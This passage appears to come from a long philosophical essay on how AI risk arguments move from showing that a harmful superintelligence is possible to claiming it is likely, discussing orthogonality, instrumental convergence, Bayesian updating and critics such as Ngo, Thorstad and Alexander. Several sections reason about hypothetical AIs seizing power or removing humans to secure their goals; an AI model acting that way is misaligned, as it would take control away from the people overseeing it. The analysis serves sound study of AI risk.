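The calculation also assumes that the demonstration refutes the whole guarantee, but a purely logical demonstration may refute only part of it. Suppose someone's 0.9 credence in the guarantee consists of 0.8 on the view that a brilliant machine with bad goals is a contradiction, and 0.1 on the view that such a machine is consistent but nobody could ever build one. A formula for an agent with unlimited computing power refutes only the first view. The remaining probabilities are 0.1 for "nobody could build it", 0.02 for harm and 0.08 for good goals anyway, and each is multiplied by five so that they sum to 1. The chance of harm becomes 0.10 rather than 0.20, and the person still has 0.5 credence in the practical guarantee that nobody could build such a machine.

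Most demonstrations in this debate are informal, so there is also a chance that they are wrong. Let *t* be the probability that somebody would come up with a demonstration this convincing if the guarantee were false, and *f* the probability that somebody would do so even if it were true. Then Bayes' theorem gives the new credence in the guarantee:

n′ = n × f / (n × f + (1 − n) × t)

If *f* is 0, the new credence is 0, as before. If *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3, a person who starts at 0.9 drops only to 0.75, and their chance of harm rises from 0.02 to 0.05. If *f* equals *t*, nothing changes. The blogger Scott Alexander recommends treating some arguments this way in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). His example is a clever argument that mainstream historians are completely wrong about the Early Bronze Age. He would agree that the argument makes complete sense but would not change his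 mind, because in a field he knows little about, false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones.

That policy seems right for somebody who can easily picture a paperclip maximizer and has nothing else to go on, since people can also easily picture transparent iron. It is much less reasonable for a written specification whose steps anybody with the training can check. Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in areas he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases.

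### When a demonstration changes the other number

Strictly, *h* is a conditional credence, which is how likely you think harmful goals are if there is no guarantee. Learning only that there is no guarantee therefore cannot change it. People do sometimes revise *h* after a thought experiment, either because they had never thought about the conditional question or because they learned more from the demonstration than that harmful goals are possible.

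One thing it can teach them is how easy counterexamples are to come by. Suppose a person is unsure which of two pictures of AI training is right. On the "fragile" picture, training produces harmful goals half of the time. On the "robust" picture, it does so 5% of the time. They give the fragile picture a credence of 1/3, so

h = 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.05 = 0.2

Now suppose a laboratory trains a small model by ordinary methods, without trying to make it misbehave, and the model turns out to have a harmful goal. Suppose this result had a probability of 0.6 on the fragile picture and 0.1 on the robust one. The credence in the fragile picture then rises to 0.75, and *h* rises to about 0.39. This single example refutes the guarantee no better than any other would, but it raises *h* because it was more likely on the fragile picture than on the robust one.

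The same reasoning can lower *h*. Suppose a team of experts tries to produce a model with a harmful goal and needs hundreds of attempts. If that much difficulty had a probability of 0.2 on the fragile picture and 0.6 on the robust one, *h* falls to about 0.11, even though the team's success still disproves the guarantee. If the team was bound to succeed on either picture, say because it wrote the harmful goal in by hand, *h* stays at 0.2. Anyone who cites a worked example as evidence of danger should therefore report how hard people had to try and how many attempts failed.

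A demonstration can also change *h* by changing which goals a person counts as harmful. The instrumental convergence thesis did this for some people who had expected a machine to hurt them only if it hated them or if somebody had programmed it to kill. Suppose a person, assuming no guarantee, assigns a probability of 0.02 to malicious goals, 0.30 to goals that are indifferent to people (such as counting sand), and 0.68 to good ones. If they count only malicious goals as harmful, their *h* is 0.02. If they then become convinced that half of the probability they put on indifferent goals belongs to goals that would lead a capable machine to take things people need, their *h* rises to 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17, even though they haven't changed their mind about which goals the machine is likely to have.

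The paperclip maximizer alone could not justify a change this large. The change needs a stronger premise, that half of the credence on indifferent goals goes to dangerous ones. Imagining one indifferent machine that turns dangerous would show only that the share is not zero.

### Does every possibility deserve some credence?

Nobody in the table had an *n* of exactly 1. Someone who did would have put no credence on the alternatives, so after ruling out the guarantee they would have nothing left to scale up, and the formula would require dividing by zero. The standard rule therefore gives such a person no way to respond when shown that they are wrong.

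In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), David Lewis used this kind of problem to argue for a principle philosophers call regularity, which says that a reasonable person gives anything possible a credence above 0. He pointed out that someone who starts at 0 would refuse to believe the thing whatever evidence turned up. Regularity would link possibility to probability, but only weakly. If it is correct, and if a paperclip maximizer is possible in the relevant sense, then it is a mistake to give the machine a credence of 0.

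The principle is hard to maintain when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, and let *x* be the probability that every toss lands heads. The first toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. The later tosses are also an endless run of fair tosses, so the probability that they all land heads should also be *x*. Therefore *x* = *x*/2, so *x* = 0. Endless heads has probability 0, even though it seems as possible as any other sequence.

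Some defenders of regularity reply that the probability is infinitesimal, meaning greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson devised the coin argument, in *How Probable Is an Infinite Sequence of Heads?* (2007), partly to block this reply, since an infinitesimal isn't equal to half of itself either. His critics answer that the two endless runs need not have exactly the same probability, because one is part of the other.

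Alan Hájek raises a more general objection in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012). He argues that for any system of numbers used to measure credence, there can be a set of possibilities too large for every member to get a positive credence. Kenny Easwaran, in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014), thinks the demand for infinitesimals rests on a mistake. People want them to distinguish the impossible from the merely very improbable, but a description of someone's credences also includes which possibilities there are, so it can record that difference even where both get the number 0.

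Not much in the AI debate depends on whether regularity is true. It would require a credence above 0 in every possibility, but not any particular amount above 0, and no fixed minimum could work for every possibility. Credences in rival alternatives sum to at most 1, so at most 100 rival final goals can have a credence of 1% or more, and at most 1,000 can have 0.1% or more. If there are a billion candidate goals, nearly all of them must get a tiny credence, including nearly all of those that somebody has described in a memorable story. "It's possible, so you can't put it at zero" is a fair reply to someone who did put it at zero, but it doesn't support a credence of 1%.

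### How can a proof teach anybody anything?

The calculation does not fit strict probability theory, which requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth and 0 in every contradiction. If the description of a paperclip maximizer is consistent, that is a fact of logic. An ideal reasoner's credence that such a machine is a contradiction would then always have been 0, not 0.8 or even 0.05, and no proof could have changed it. But people do learn from proofs. Mathematicians who were unsure of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026 were not unreasonable, and they learned something when the proof arrived.

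The same difficulty arises in the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory could account for. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity implies the extra shift, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But they were already almost certain that the shift occurred, so conditioning on it should barely have changed their credence in general relativity. Clark Glymour raised this problem for Bayesians in 1980.

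Daniel Garber proposed a solution in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). In 1915, Einstein learned that his theory implies the shift, which was already known. Garber therefore treats "theory T implies evidence E" as a separate statement that a reasoner can be unsure about. The reasoner must still respect simple logic, such as how "and" and "not" work. They must also respect the new statement's meaning, so that anyone certain of both T and "T implies E" is certain of E. Garber proved that credences can meet these conditions while every interesting implication has a credence strictly between 0 and 1. Discovering an implication can then raise the credence in a theory, just as any other discovery can.

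On this approach, a reasonable person can be unsure that a given description of a paperclip maximizer contains no contradiction, and *n* can be 0.9 without their having made a mistake. If they work through the description and find that it is consistent, they learn something and should update.

Garber's proof is itself a possibility demonstration, and critics treated it as one. He showed that learning the implication supports the theory on some coherent credences. John Earman and others asked under what conditions learning it *must* support the theory, and whether the physicists of 1915 met them. Those are the right questions, but they don't count against the proof, because Garber was replying to people who thought the Bayesian framework left no room for logical learning.

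### Explaining how something could happen

Philosophers of science call an account of how an event could have happened a how-possibly explanation. The paperclip case gives a similar account for a machine. William Dray introduced the term in the 1950s for explanations given to someone who is puzzled because something they thought impossible has happened. In one of his examples, a baseball announcer on the radio reports that a fielder has caught a ball heading for a spot high on the fence. The listener knows that the spot is far out of anyone's reach, and is puzzled until they learn that a ladder led up to a platform for the scorekeeper. Knowing about the ladder removes the listener's reason for thinking the catch impossible, but it doesn't show that the catch was to be expected.

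In Dray's example the catch had really happened. Later writers use "how-possibly explanation" more widely, for any account of what *could* cause something, and they disagree about how it differs from an ordinary explanation. In *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, Verreault-Julien (2018) argues that an ordinary explanation supports the claim that one thing happened because of another, while a how-possibly explanation supports only the claim that it could have.

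The standard example is a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published around 1970. He placed two kinds of coin on a board with some empty squares. Each coin stands for a household, which is content if at least, say, a third of its neighbors are of its own kind. A household that isn't content moves to an empty square where it would be. Each move changes the household's old and new neighborhoods, which may make others move. The board usually ends up divided into large blocks of one kind, with far more separation than any household needs to be content.

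Many people had assumed that a sharply divided city must be the work of residents who want to live apart. Schelling's board is a counterexample, but it doesn't explain why any actual city is divided. The calculation works as before. Let *n* be someone's credence that strong prejudice is always needed, and *h* their credence that mild preferences divided Chicago, supposing that mild preferences can divide a city. The model lowers *n*, but to learn about *h*, they would have to find out what households in Chicago wanted, and how far laws, lenders and violence kept black families out of white neighborhoods.

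Even a model whose parts are all accurate can leave open whether *h* is true. Verreault-Julien (2023) argues in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* that a simple model may correctly represent both an outcome and the factor meant to explain it, and still show only a possible explanation. Chicago may be segregated, and its residents may have just the mild preferences in Schelling's model, even if something else caused the segregation. Similarly, if an AI system with a badly specified goal one day causes harm, the paperclip story will be a possible explanation, but investigators will still have to check whether the goal was the cause.

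People can learn from a model as bare as Schelling's, according to Till Grüne-Yanoff, a philosopher of economics. He calls a model "minimal" if it doesn't resemble any real system and isn't built on accepted laws. He thinks a minimal model can give people reason to be less confident that something is necessary or impossible, provided that the model is credible enough to count as a relevant possibility. He accepts that such a model doesn't support conclusions about a particular real situation unless somebody adds facts about the world.

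Fumagalli (2016), in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, rejects even this. He complains that defenders of minimal models never explain which features of the models teach us anything about the world, and he questions what they mean by "minimal". If a minimal model has no similarity at all to real cities, it is unclear how studying it could justify changing our minds about them. If a model counts as minimal so long as nobody has yet established that it resembles a real target, the claim that people can learn from minimal models is trivial. And perhaps no model is minimal in the strict sense, since almost any two things are alike in some way, in which case the thesis doesn't apply to any model.

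Fumagalli seems right that there has to be some link between a model and its target, but the link can be quite weak, depending on the claim the model is used to challenge. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, called tortoises, that steered toward light and around obstacles. A tortoise didn't need to resemble a living animal to refute the claim that no mere mechanism could seek a goal, because it was itself a mechanism that sought a goal. Schelling's coins are weaker evidence because they are used to challenge a claim about cities, and a board of coins isn't a city. The model counts against that claim only because real households plausibly have preferences somewhat like those assigned to the coins and move for somewhat similar reasons.

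The formula for an unlimited paperclip maximizer is like the tortoise when it is used against the claim that no agent of any kind could be brilliant and amoral. Using it against the claim that nobody could build such a machine is more like the case of the coins, and requires an argument that buildable machines resemble the unlimited agent in the respects that matter.

### A dispute over the default

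The calculation helps with an argument in the comments under a post by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. In the post, Ngo separates claims about how training shapes an AI from claims about the finished AI. He describes the orthogonality thesis as fairly weak because it leaves open which minds people are likely to build. One commenter replied that the classic arguments had refuted two views that were surprisingly popular at the time. The first was that a smarter AI would necessarily be good, because it would work out what is right or what people intended. The second was that an AI wouldn't lie to people, hurt them or take their resources unless it wanted to do so for its own sake, for instance out of hatred.

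Ngo replied that, if so, people had jumped too far, from "other people are wrong" to "arguments for AI risk are right". He said that showing something is possible is "very far from" showing that it is the default outcome.

The commenter disagreed, at least for somebody who knows nothing about what AI will be like or how people will build it. He compared this to meeting a stranger who is playing a role-playing game with a loaded, many-sided die marked with symbols. At first you think that one particular symbol makes something bad happen. Then the player tells you that something bad happens *unless* one particular symbol comes up. The commenter argued that you should now expect a bad result by default, even though you know the symbols aren't equally likely.

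He is right about the die if you have no idea who loaded it or why. With 20 sides, it is then natural to go from a 5% chance of a bad result to 95%, though this treats ignorance as a reason for equal probabilities, which is a disputed rule. A clue about the loading makes a large difference. Suppose you are 80% sure that the player loaded the die to avoid bad results and manages to do so 95% of the time, whatever the rules are. Otherwise, you treat the sides as equally likely. Your credence in a bad result was 0.05 under the rules as you first understood them. Under the corrected rules, it is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23. The correction was worth having because it makes a bad result more than four times as likely, but a good result is still more likely than a bad one.

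So a lot depends on how people's efforts to build a safe AI compare with the player's loading. Ngo appealed to earlier technology, which has mostly done what its builders wanted. The commenter called this "reference class tennis", since one could equally compare AI to a new invasive species, or point to the side effects that most new technologies have had. He has a point, because the worry about a paperclip machine is what it would do besides making paperclips.

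Ngo also raised a bigger problem with the analogy. The player tells you that all the symbols but one are bad, while in the AI case it is disputed whether most possible goals are bad. Learning that a paperclip maximizer is possible is like learning that the die has at least one bad side. The reversal requires showing that the great majority of possible goals are bad, and Ngo objected that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence refers only to "a wide range" of goals. (Ngo later noticed that Bostrom does write "almost all" in the paragraph before.) The commenter denied that his analogy depended on the majority claim, but it is hard to see how the die could support his conclusion without it.

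He argued for the majority claim on the grounds that every goal people had imagined for a superintelligence led to catastrophe once it was spelled out in detail. This included goals that researchers had chosen for their modesty, such as "put this strawberry on that plate, then do nothing else". Ngo answered that this proves too much, because he is a general intelligence himself and can want to put a strawberry on a plate without endangering anybody. In his view, the failures show only that nobody can write the strawberry goal as a simple scoring rule that is safe for a superintelligence to maximize. But nobody knows how to put any simple scoring rule into a general AI, so he saw no reason to treat such rules as the normal kind of goal.

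The commenter then imagined Ngo waking up in the body of a giant robot on an alien planet, where slow and foolish aliens have left their tools lying around and are ordering him to put a berry on a plate. He could easily overpower them, take over their computers and rescue everyone back on Earth, so presumably he would not put the berry on the plate. The scenario is a good demonstration that a person's harmlessness around strawberries may come from limited power and values shared with the people nearby, rather than from limited goals. It does not show that limited goals are rare or unstable. Ngo's own example has a similar weakness, because one harmless strawberry-placer shows that such minds are possible, but not that training would produce them.

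The other analogy in the exchange concerns the most distant Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way. The commenter shows a map, evidently of Earth, and points out that everyone can be very confident the planet doesn't look like it, even though nobody has seen the planet's surface. The map is such a tiny region of the space of possible surfaces that it matters little that planets are not random draws from that space, or that the one Earth-sized planet whose surface people know well matches the map perfectly. In the same way, he argues, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that AI will be fine by default.

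This analogy is weaker than the one with the die. We can be confident about the planet because nothing in nature copies Earth's coastlines onto other planets, but an AI company is trying, well or badly, to reach a particular region of the space of goals. In another reply under the same post, Ngo borrowed an example from Garfinkel: almost all the ways of putting together a car leave out the steering wheel, but we can infer very little from that about the cars people make.

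The planet argument also counts equally against every detailed map. It gives us as much reason to doubt that an AI will have exactly the goal of maximizing paperclips as to doubt that it will have exactly the values of some human being. To make it an argument for danger, we have to add that the acceptable goals are as narrow a target as a map of Earth, rather than a broad one like "has some dry land". Ngo disputed this step, writing that people don't understand the space of goals well enough to say that everything outside a "very small region" leads to disaster. He thought the argument was circular because it assumed that goals are normally unlimited in scope and concerned only with outcomes. The commenter didn't think he was assuming this but allowed that he might be.

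The burden of proof doesn't really apply to credences. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in disaster has a credence of 0.8 in its absence, and if either number needs justifying, so does the other. A burden of proof makes more sense for decisions, such as who has to show what before a company releases a model.

The word "default" can also be misleading about likelihood. The commenter suggested that AI takeover could count as the default because avoiding it would take something special, such as successful alignment. In that sense, bread left in a hot oven burns by default because somebody has to take it out, yet most loaves don't burn. Someone who accepts that disaster will happen if nobody acts still needs to know how likely people are to act and how well their efforts will work.

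Ngo and the commenter ended up with closer views than their analogies suggest. Ngo agreed that people were right to take the risk more seriously because of the classic arguments, and he gave those arguments a lot of credit. But he thought some people had changed their minds too much, and cited Yudkowsky's view that the default path has roughly no chance of success. The commenter thought there was a 50% chance that people had gone too far.

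## Where do AI risk arguments move from possible to likely without saying so?

The jump from possible to likely that Ngo complained about tends to happen in four places: in the use of the word "orthogonal", in remarks about which goals are easy to build, in the step from what would help an agent to what the agent will do, and in the use of the word "default". Each time, the claim about likelihood depends on a premise that the writer or the reader has left unstated. Without that premise, the argument supports only a possibility, but finding the gap doesn't refute the conclusion, because somebody may well have defended the premise elsewhere.

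### "Orthogonal"

Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, and Bostrom uses "orthogonal" to describe a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point stands for "a logically possible artificial agent". People who work with data often use the word to mean "uncorrelated". In that sense, knowing an AI's intelligence would not help you predict its goals. But intelligence and goals could be correlated even if every combination of them is possible. A graph of people's heights and weights also has axes at right angles, and a very tall person can weigh very little, but tall people still tend to be heavier.

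Suppose that developers build 1,000 AIs, half of them highly intelligent. Of the 500 intelligent ones, 25 have harmful goals, and of the other 500, 250 do. Both levels of intelligence occur with both kinds of goal, so every combination is possible. Yet the share with harmful goals falls from 50% to 5% as intelligence rises. For intelligence to tell you nothing about harm, the two shares would have to be equal:

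P(harmful goal | high intelligence) = P(harmful goal | low intelligence)

Even this would not make harm likely, because both shares could be 5%. So anyone who argues from orthogonality that a superintelligence will probably have harmful goals has to add the premise that most of the highly intelligent AIs people are likely to build have harmful goals.

Bostrom's wording makes it easy to confuse which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible with which are likely. In his 2012 paper, he writes that intelligence and final goals are axes along which possible agents "can freely vary". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he calls them "independent variables", which a statistician would naturally take as a claim about frequencies, although he explains in the same sentence that any level of intelligence "could be combined" with any goal. He opens the next chapter by calling the link between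 intelligence and goals "extremely loose". He probably didn't mean that they are uncorrelated in practice. He expects an AI's goals to depend on its designers' competence, and competent designers might well build AIs that are both more intelligent and closer to what they wanted.

Some later writers have gone further. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes the scenario most closely associated with Bostrom's book, in which one AI designs better and better versions of itself. He writes that its aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. That is a claim about likelihood, which the orthogonality thesis can't support, though different aims need not be harmful. In a paper comparing work on AI safety and emergency food supplies, David Denkenberger and colleagues call the goals of such an AI "essentially arbitrary" and cite Bostrom. "Arbitrary" could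 mean that the goals could be anything, or that they are as unpredictable as a random draw.

Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 years on* (2024) gives "orthogonal" a third meaning, "at variance with", when it summarizes Bostrom as holding that a superintelligence's goals may be "orthogonal to" humanity's. Bostrom was comparing an AI's goals with its intelligence, not with anyone else's goals. Quillette's definition already includes the conflict with human goals that the argument was supposed to establish.

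It is hard to tell how common such readings are. One critic of the thesis's name ran two online polls about what it implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that there is no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Somebody then pointed out that "no relationship" might just mean that neither logically implies the other. In a differently worded version, 10 of 13 people chose answers about theoretical possibility, but an early commenter had called the statistical reading clearly false, which may have discouraged others from choosing it. Given these flaws and the few respondents, the polls mainly show that the answers depend on how the question is worded.

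The ambiguity matters most when someone challenges the argument. A speaker may begin by treating harmful AI as nearly certain, retreat to the claim that it is possible when someone objects, and return to near-certainty once the objections stop. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument. A more moderate position is that there is a substantial chance of harmful AI and that people should be careful until they know more. This may well be right, but it needs evidence beyond a demonstration that harmful AI is possible.

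### "Easier to create"

The second jump comes between two consecutive sentences. Bostrom writes that one can "easily conceive" of an AI that counts grains of sand or maximizes paperclips. He begins the next sentence with "In fact" and claims that such an AI would be easier to create than one with human-like values. "In fact" suggests that he is strengthening the same claim, but he has moved from what people can imagine to what engineers can build.

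*Superintelligence* adds some support for the second claim. It is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a computer has calculated and stored, but very hard to write one that measures human flourishing. Bostrom also expects the simple goal to be easier for an AI to learn. He concludes that a programmer would choose a simple goal if they focused on getting the AI to work as quickly as possible, without much concern for what exactly it would do.

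That argument does address likelihood, but it assumes that developers will install whichever goal takes the least effort. Ease alone doesn't show that they will. Houses are easier to build without plumbing, but few new houses lack it, because buyers insist on it. A probability estimate would have to account for how many developers will choose the easiest goal, and how often the others will try for a better one and fail.

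The argument also assumes that somebody has to write the goal down. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that goals could go badly wrong if programmers had to hard-code them as simple instructions, such as maximizing video watch time. But he denies that we can assume a superintelligence would need to get its goals this way. As an illustration, he told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, a plan the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined for such a machine. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

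The answer shows that the model could work out which actions people would object to. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do if it had the power to act. An AI can predict moral objections without caring about them, as Häggström's Go machine does. Still, the example counts against the picture of a machine that receives one short instruction and has no idea what else its makers value.

### From useful to catastrophic

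Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis has an inference in the middle, marked by the words "implying that". Thorstad splits it there into two claims and adds a third, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs:

- **Goal Realization:** there are things that would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
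- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with existentially catastrophic results.

His own attitude to money shows why the first doesn't imply the others. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he pursues it in ordinary ways, such as earning a salary. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people are like this. Few seek great power at serious cost to others, and very few seek permanent control over humanity, partly because most people would find it unappealing.

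The missing premise is that AIs will care too little about people, compared with their other goals, for harm to people to deter them. Suppose an AI values completing its task at 10 and leaving people in control at *c*. It has a 60% chance of completing the task if it leaves them in control and a 99% chance if it seizes power. By seizing power, it gains an expected 0.39 × 10 = 3.9 from the task but loses *c*. Power makes the task more likely to succeed whatever *c* is, but the AI will seize power only if *c* is below 3.9.

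Thorstad describes two ways an AI could be misaligned enough to seize power. In "catastrophic underweighting", it cares much less than it should about people losing power, so *c* is too small. In "rapid swamping", it may care about people but values its other goals so highly that they outweigh the loss. For example, if the task is worth 1,000 to the AI, seizing power gains it 390, which is more than even a *c* of 100. Misalignment alone doesn't imply either. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

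Defenders of the risk argument can reasonably reply that the bank is safe because some of Thorstad's goals concern other people, not because he has several goals. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and drawing pins would have no more reason to spare anybody than one that wanted only paperclips. Catastrophe also doesn't require a wide range of agents to seek total power if the first superintelligence does so and nobody can stop it. So the debate depends on what goals that AI is likely to have, which we can't infer from the bank example or the usefulness of power. Thorstad finds no existing case of misaligned goals that comes close to the severity needed, and he doubts that theorems about most goals can substitute for such a case.

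Some authors leave this gap open. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), on economic growth and existential risk, states that any open-ended final goal of a transformative AI (TAI) "implies that the TAI will also follow" goals such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. "Open-ended" supplies part of the missing premise, because an agent that can always do more toward its goal can always use more resources. But the agent could still have another goal that would hold it back.

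The same paper lists at least six reasons why aligning AI is hard, and the first is that any level of intelligence "can be coupled with any final goal". But a combination can be possible without being hard to avoid. A pianist of any ability can have any taste in food, but it isn't hard to find a good pianist who likes bread. Other reasons on the list bear more directly on difficulty: people don't know exactly what they value, and an AI's final goals may deviate from the ones its trainers specified.

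Christian Tarsney makes the steps explicit in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He thinks two further premises are needed to get from a default tendency to seek power to a catastrophic risk. The first is that developers will find it hard to be very confident, before they release an AI, that they have trained the tendency out of it. Tarsney supports this with the orthogonality thesis and the separate claim that alignment is difficult. The second is that an AI with superhuman abilities that values power as a means would pose catastrophic risks. For instance, it might take power from people, use its power for terrible final goals, or harm people to prevent them from threatening it later.

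He concludes from the first premise that people shouldn't be "*extremely* confident" that a new AI won't seek power, which is a much weaker claim than that it probably will. If "extremely confident" means a credence above 0.99, his conclusion rules out a credence in power-seeking below 0.01 but allows any from 0.01 to 1. He also says he isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument, because it is unclear whether alignment will be a hard problem.

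### "Default outcome"

Bostrom describes existential catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome" in a chapter of *Superintelligence* called "Is the default outcome doom?" The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses are only part of his argument there.

Bostrom's argument begins with his claim from earlier in the book that the first superintelligence might well gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that nobody else could stop it from shaping the future. What happens next would depend on its goals. He infers from orthogonality only that people can't assume those goals would be good. He then repeats his remark about ease, saying that a machine that values only the digits of pi is no less possible than a benevolent one and "technically a lot easier" to build. He concludes from this that, "absent a special effort", the first superintelligence may have some such goal.

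Next, he argues from instrumental convergence that an AI with such a goal would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats. People could be threats, they consist of atoms the AI could use, and they depend on many other resources it might take. He concludes that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike human ones, and "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources without limit, so the outcome could easily be human extinction.

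The phrases "may", "could easily" and "would likely" don't determine a probability. Suppose one reader takes them to mean 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, each conditional on the steps before it. The chance that all three steps hold is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 8%. Another reader who takes them to mean 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gets about 50%. Both readings are reasonable, and both readers still have to estimate how often an AI with such reasons would act on them and succeed.

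*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), a formal reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, shows how much stronger the premises must be to support a claim about what is likely. One premise is that a superintelligence has the means to bring any resources on earth under its control. Another is that *all* superintelligent systems, "no matter what their final goals", are likely to try to acquire as many resources as possible. Bostrom had made the weaker claim that resources help with an extremely wide range of goals. The reconstruction's conclusion that a superintelligent system "is likely to" take control of everything follows only from the stronger premises.

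"Default" here describes what happens if nobody steps in, as with the bread left in the oven. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist whose papers preceded Bostrom's, defined the basic drives of AI as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's "absent a special effort" plays the same role. Nordmann warns about arguments in which an "if" at the beginning of a sentence has become a fact by the end, and that can easily happen here. Suppose that disaster has a probability of 0.8 if nobody makes a special effort, and that developers have a 90% chance of making one. If such efforts fail 10% of the time, the overall chance of disaster is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. If they fail 70% of the time, it is 0.71. An argument that moves from "disaster is the default" to "disaster is likely" therefore needs a further premise, that the effort won't happen or won't work.

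Others often drop the claim's qualifications when they repeat it. Quillette summarizes it as "The default outcome is (very likely) doom." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, makes its own claim, which is stronger than Bostrom's. *The Problem* states MIRI's belief that human extinction is "the default outcome" if governments do not intervene to halt development. MIRI states the condition and presents the claim as a belief about what will happen, so the move from possible to likely is not hidden and readers can ask directly for its evidence.

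### What the authors do say

Many writers accused of confusing "possible" with "likely" draw the distinction themselves. Bostrom ends his chapter on the powers of a superintelligence by warning that "'could' is different from 'would'". After outlining the case for catastrophe, he admits that it has "loose ends", and that it might seem incredible that a project would release an AI without strong grounds for trusting it. He spends much of the rest of the book on whether people could control such a machine or give it better goals. The outline is a preliminary argument, and critics shouldn't treat it as his whole case.

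In a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky argued from orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility of rapid progress that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. A critic quoted this and objected that it shows only that AI will not *necessarily* be aligned. But right after the quoted passage, Yudkowsky says there are "further reasons" why the problem might be difficult to solve. Those reasons might be bad, but his case for difficulty has to be judged on them.

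The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is harder to misread in this way. In Thorstad's account of its argument, only the first premise is about what will become possible, which is building powerful AI agents affordably by 2070. Later premises are that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. This last premise is about the selection process, and imagining a machine could not establish it. Carlsmith also makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so a reader can assign each a probability and multiply them.

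Fair complaints that an argument moves from possible to likely without saying so are usually about a particular sentence, or what people remember of a book, rather than the best version of the author's case. Critics are often wrong to say that the risk argument consists only of possibilities, but its advocates have made that mistake easier by calling a modest thesis "orthogonality", a name that suggests a stronger claim.

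### The same mistake in reverse

Critics can also go from "nobody has shown that this is likely" to "this is too unlikely to matter". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of doing this in a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody could foresee those of fire or the printing press. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and concluded that the risk should not impress people very much and that "we should take the plunge". Alexander uses the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the inference that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine.

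Alexander considers three premises that might support Cowen's argument. The first is that very few things kill humanity, so the starting probability should be very low. Alexander replies that the starting probability depends on what AI is compared to. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species succeeded its predecessor, and says that the predecessor was wiped out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. One could dispute the second count, since extinct human relatives may have disappeared for several reasons, but Cowen hadn't argued for any comparison.

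The second premise is that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so if there are 100 of them, the chance of extinction is 1%. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the earth. Its crew might be scientists, missionaries, or traders looking for uranium, or they might kill everybody. Listing more harmless possibilities doesn't make the ship any safer. The third premise is that the chance of anything unproven is zero. Alexander compares this to doctors who said early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence of spread between people, before anyone had done the studies.

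Alexander's own advice has a similar weakness. He writes that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But by similar reasoning, someone totally uncertain about whether AI will leave humanity extinct, diminished or flourishing should give extinction a probability of one third. The number depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which is his own objection to counting futures. He doesn't use the 50% rule for his estimate of a 33% chance of extinction, which he says comes from having thought about the question a lot.

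Cowen does make one sound point, which is that destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future in which things hold together. A person who keeps arguing about AI may therefore grow more pessimistic whatever the truth is. If so, a persuasive story of doom is weaker evidence than it seems. But discounting that evidence moves people back toward their earlier credence, and Cowen doesn't say why that credence should have been low.

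The defenders sometimes make the same inference in the opposite direction. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, says its author doesn't see why there should be "more than 90% chance" of AI progressing at a survivable pace. Not seeing a reason for confidence in survival doesn't establish a 10% risk, just as not seeing a reason for alarm doesn't establish a 0.1% risk. Hanson complained that the other side had offered "only" an appeal to uncertainty, although the scenario needed several other assumptions. That complaint is fair, but it isn't evidence that the assumptions are false.

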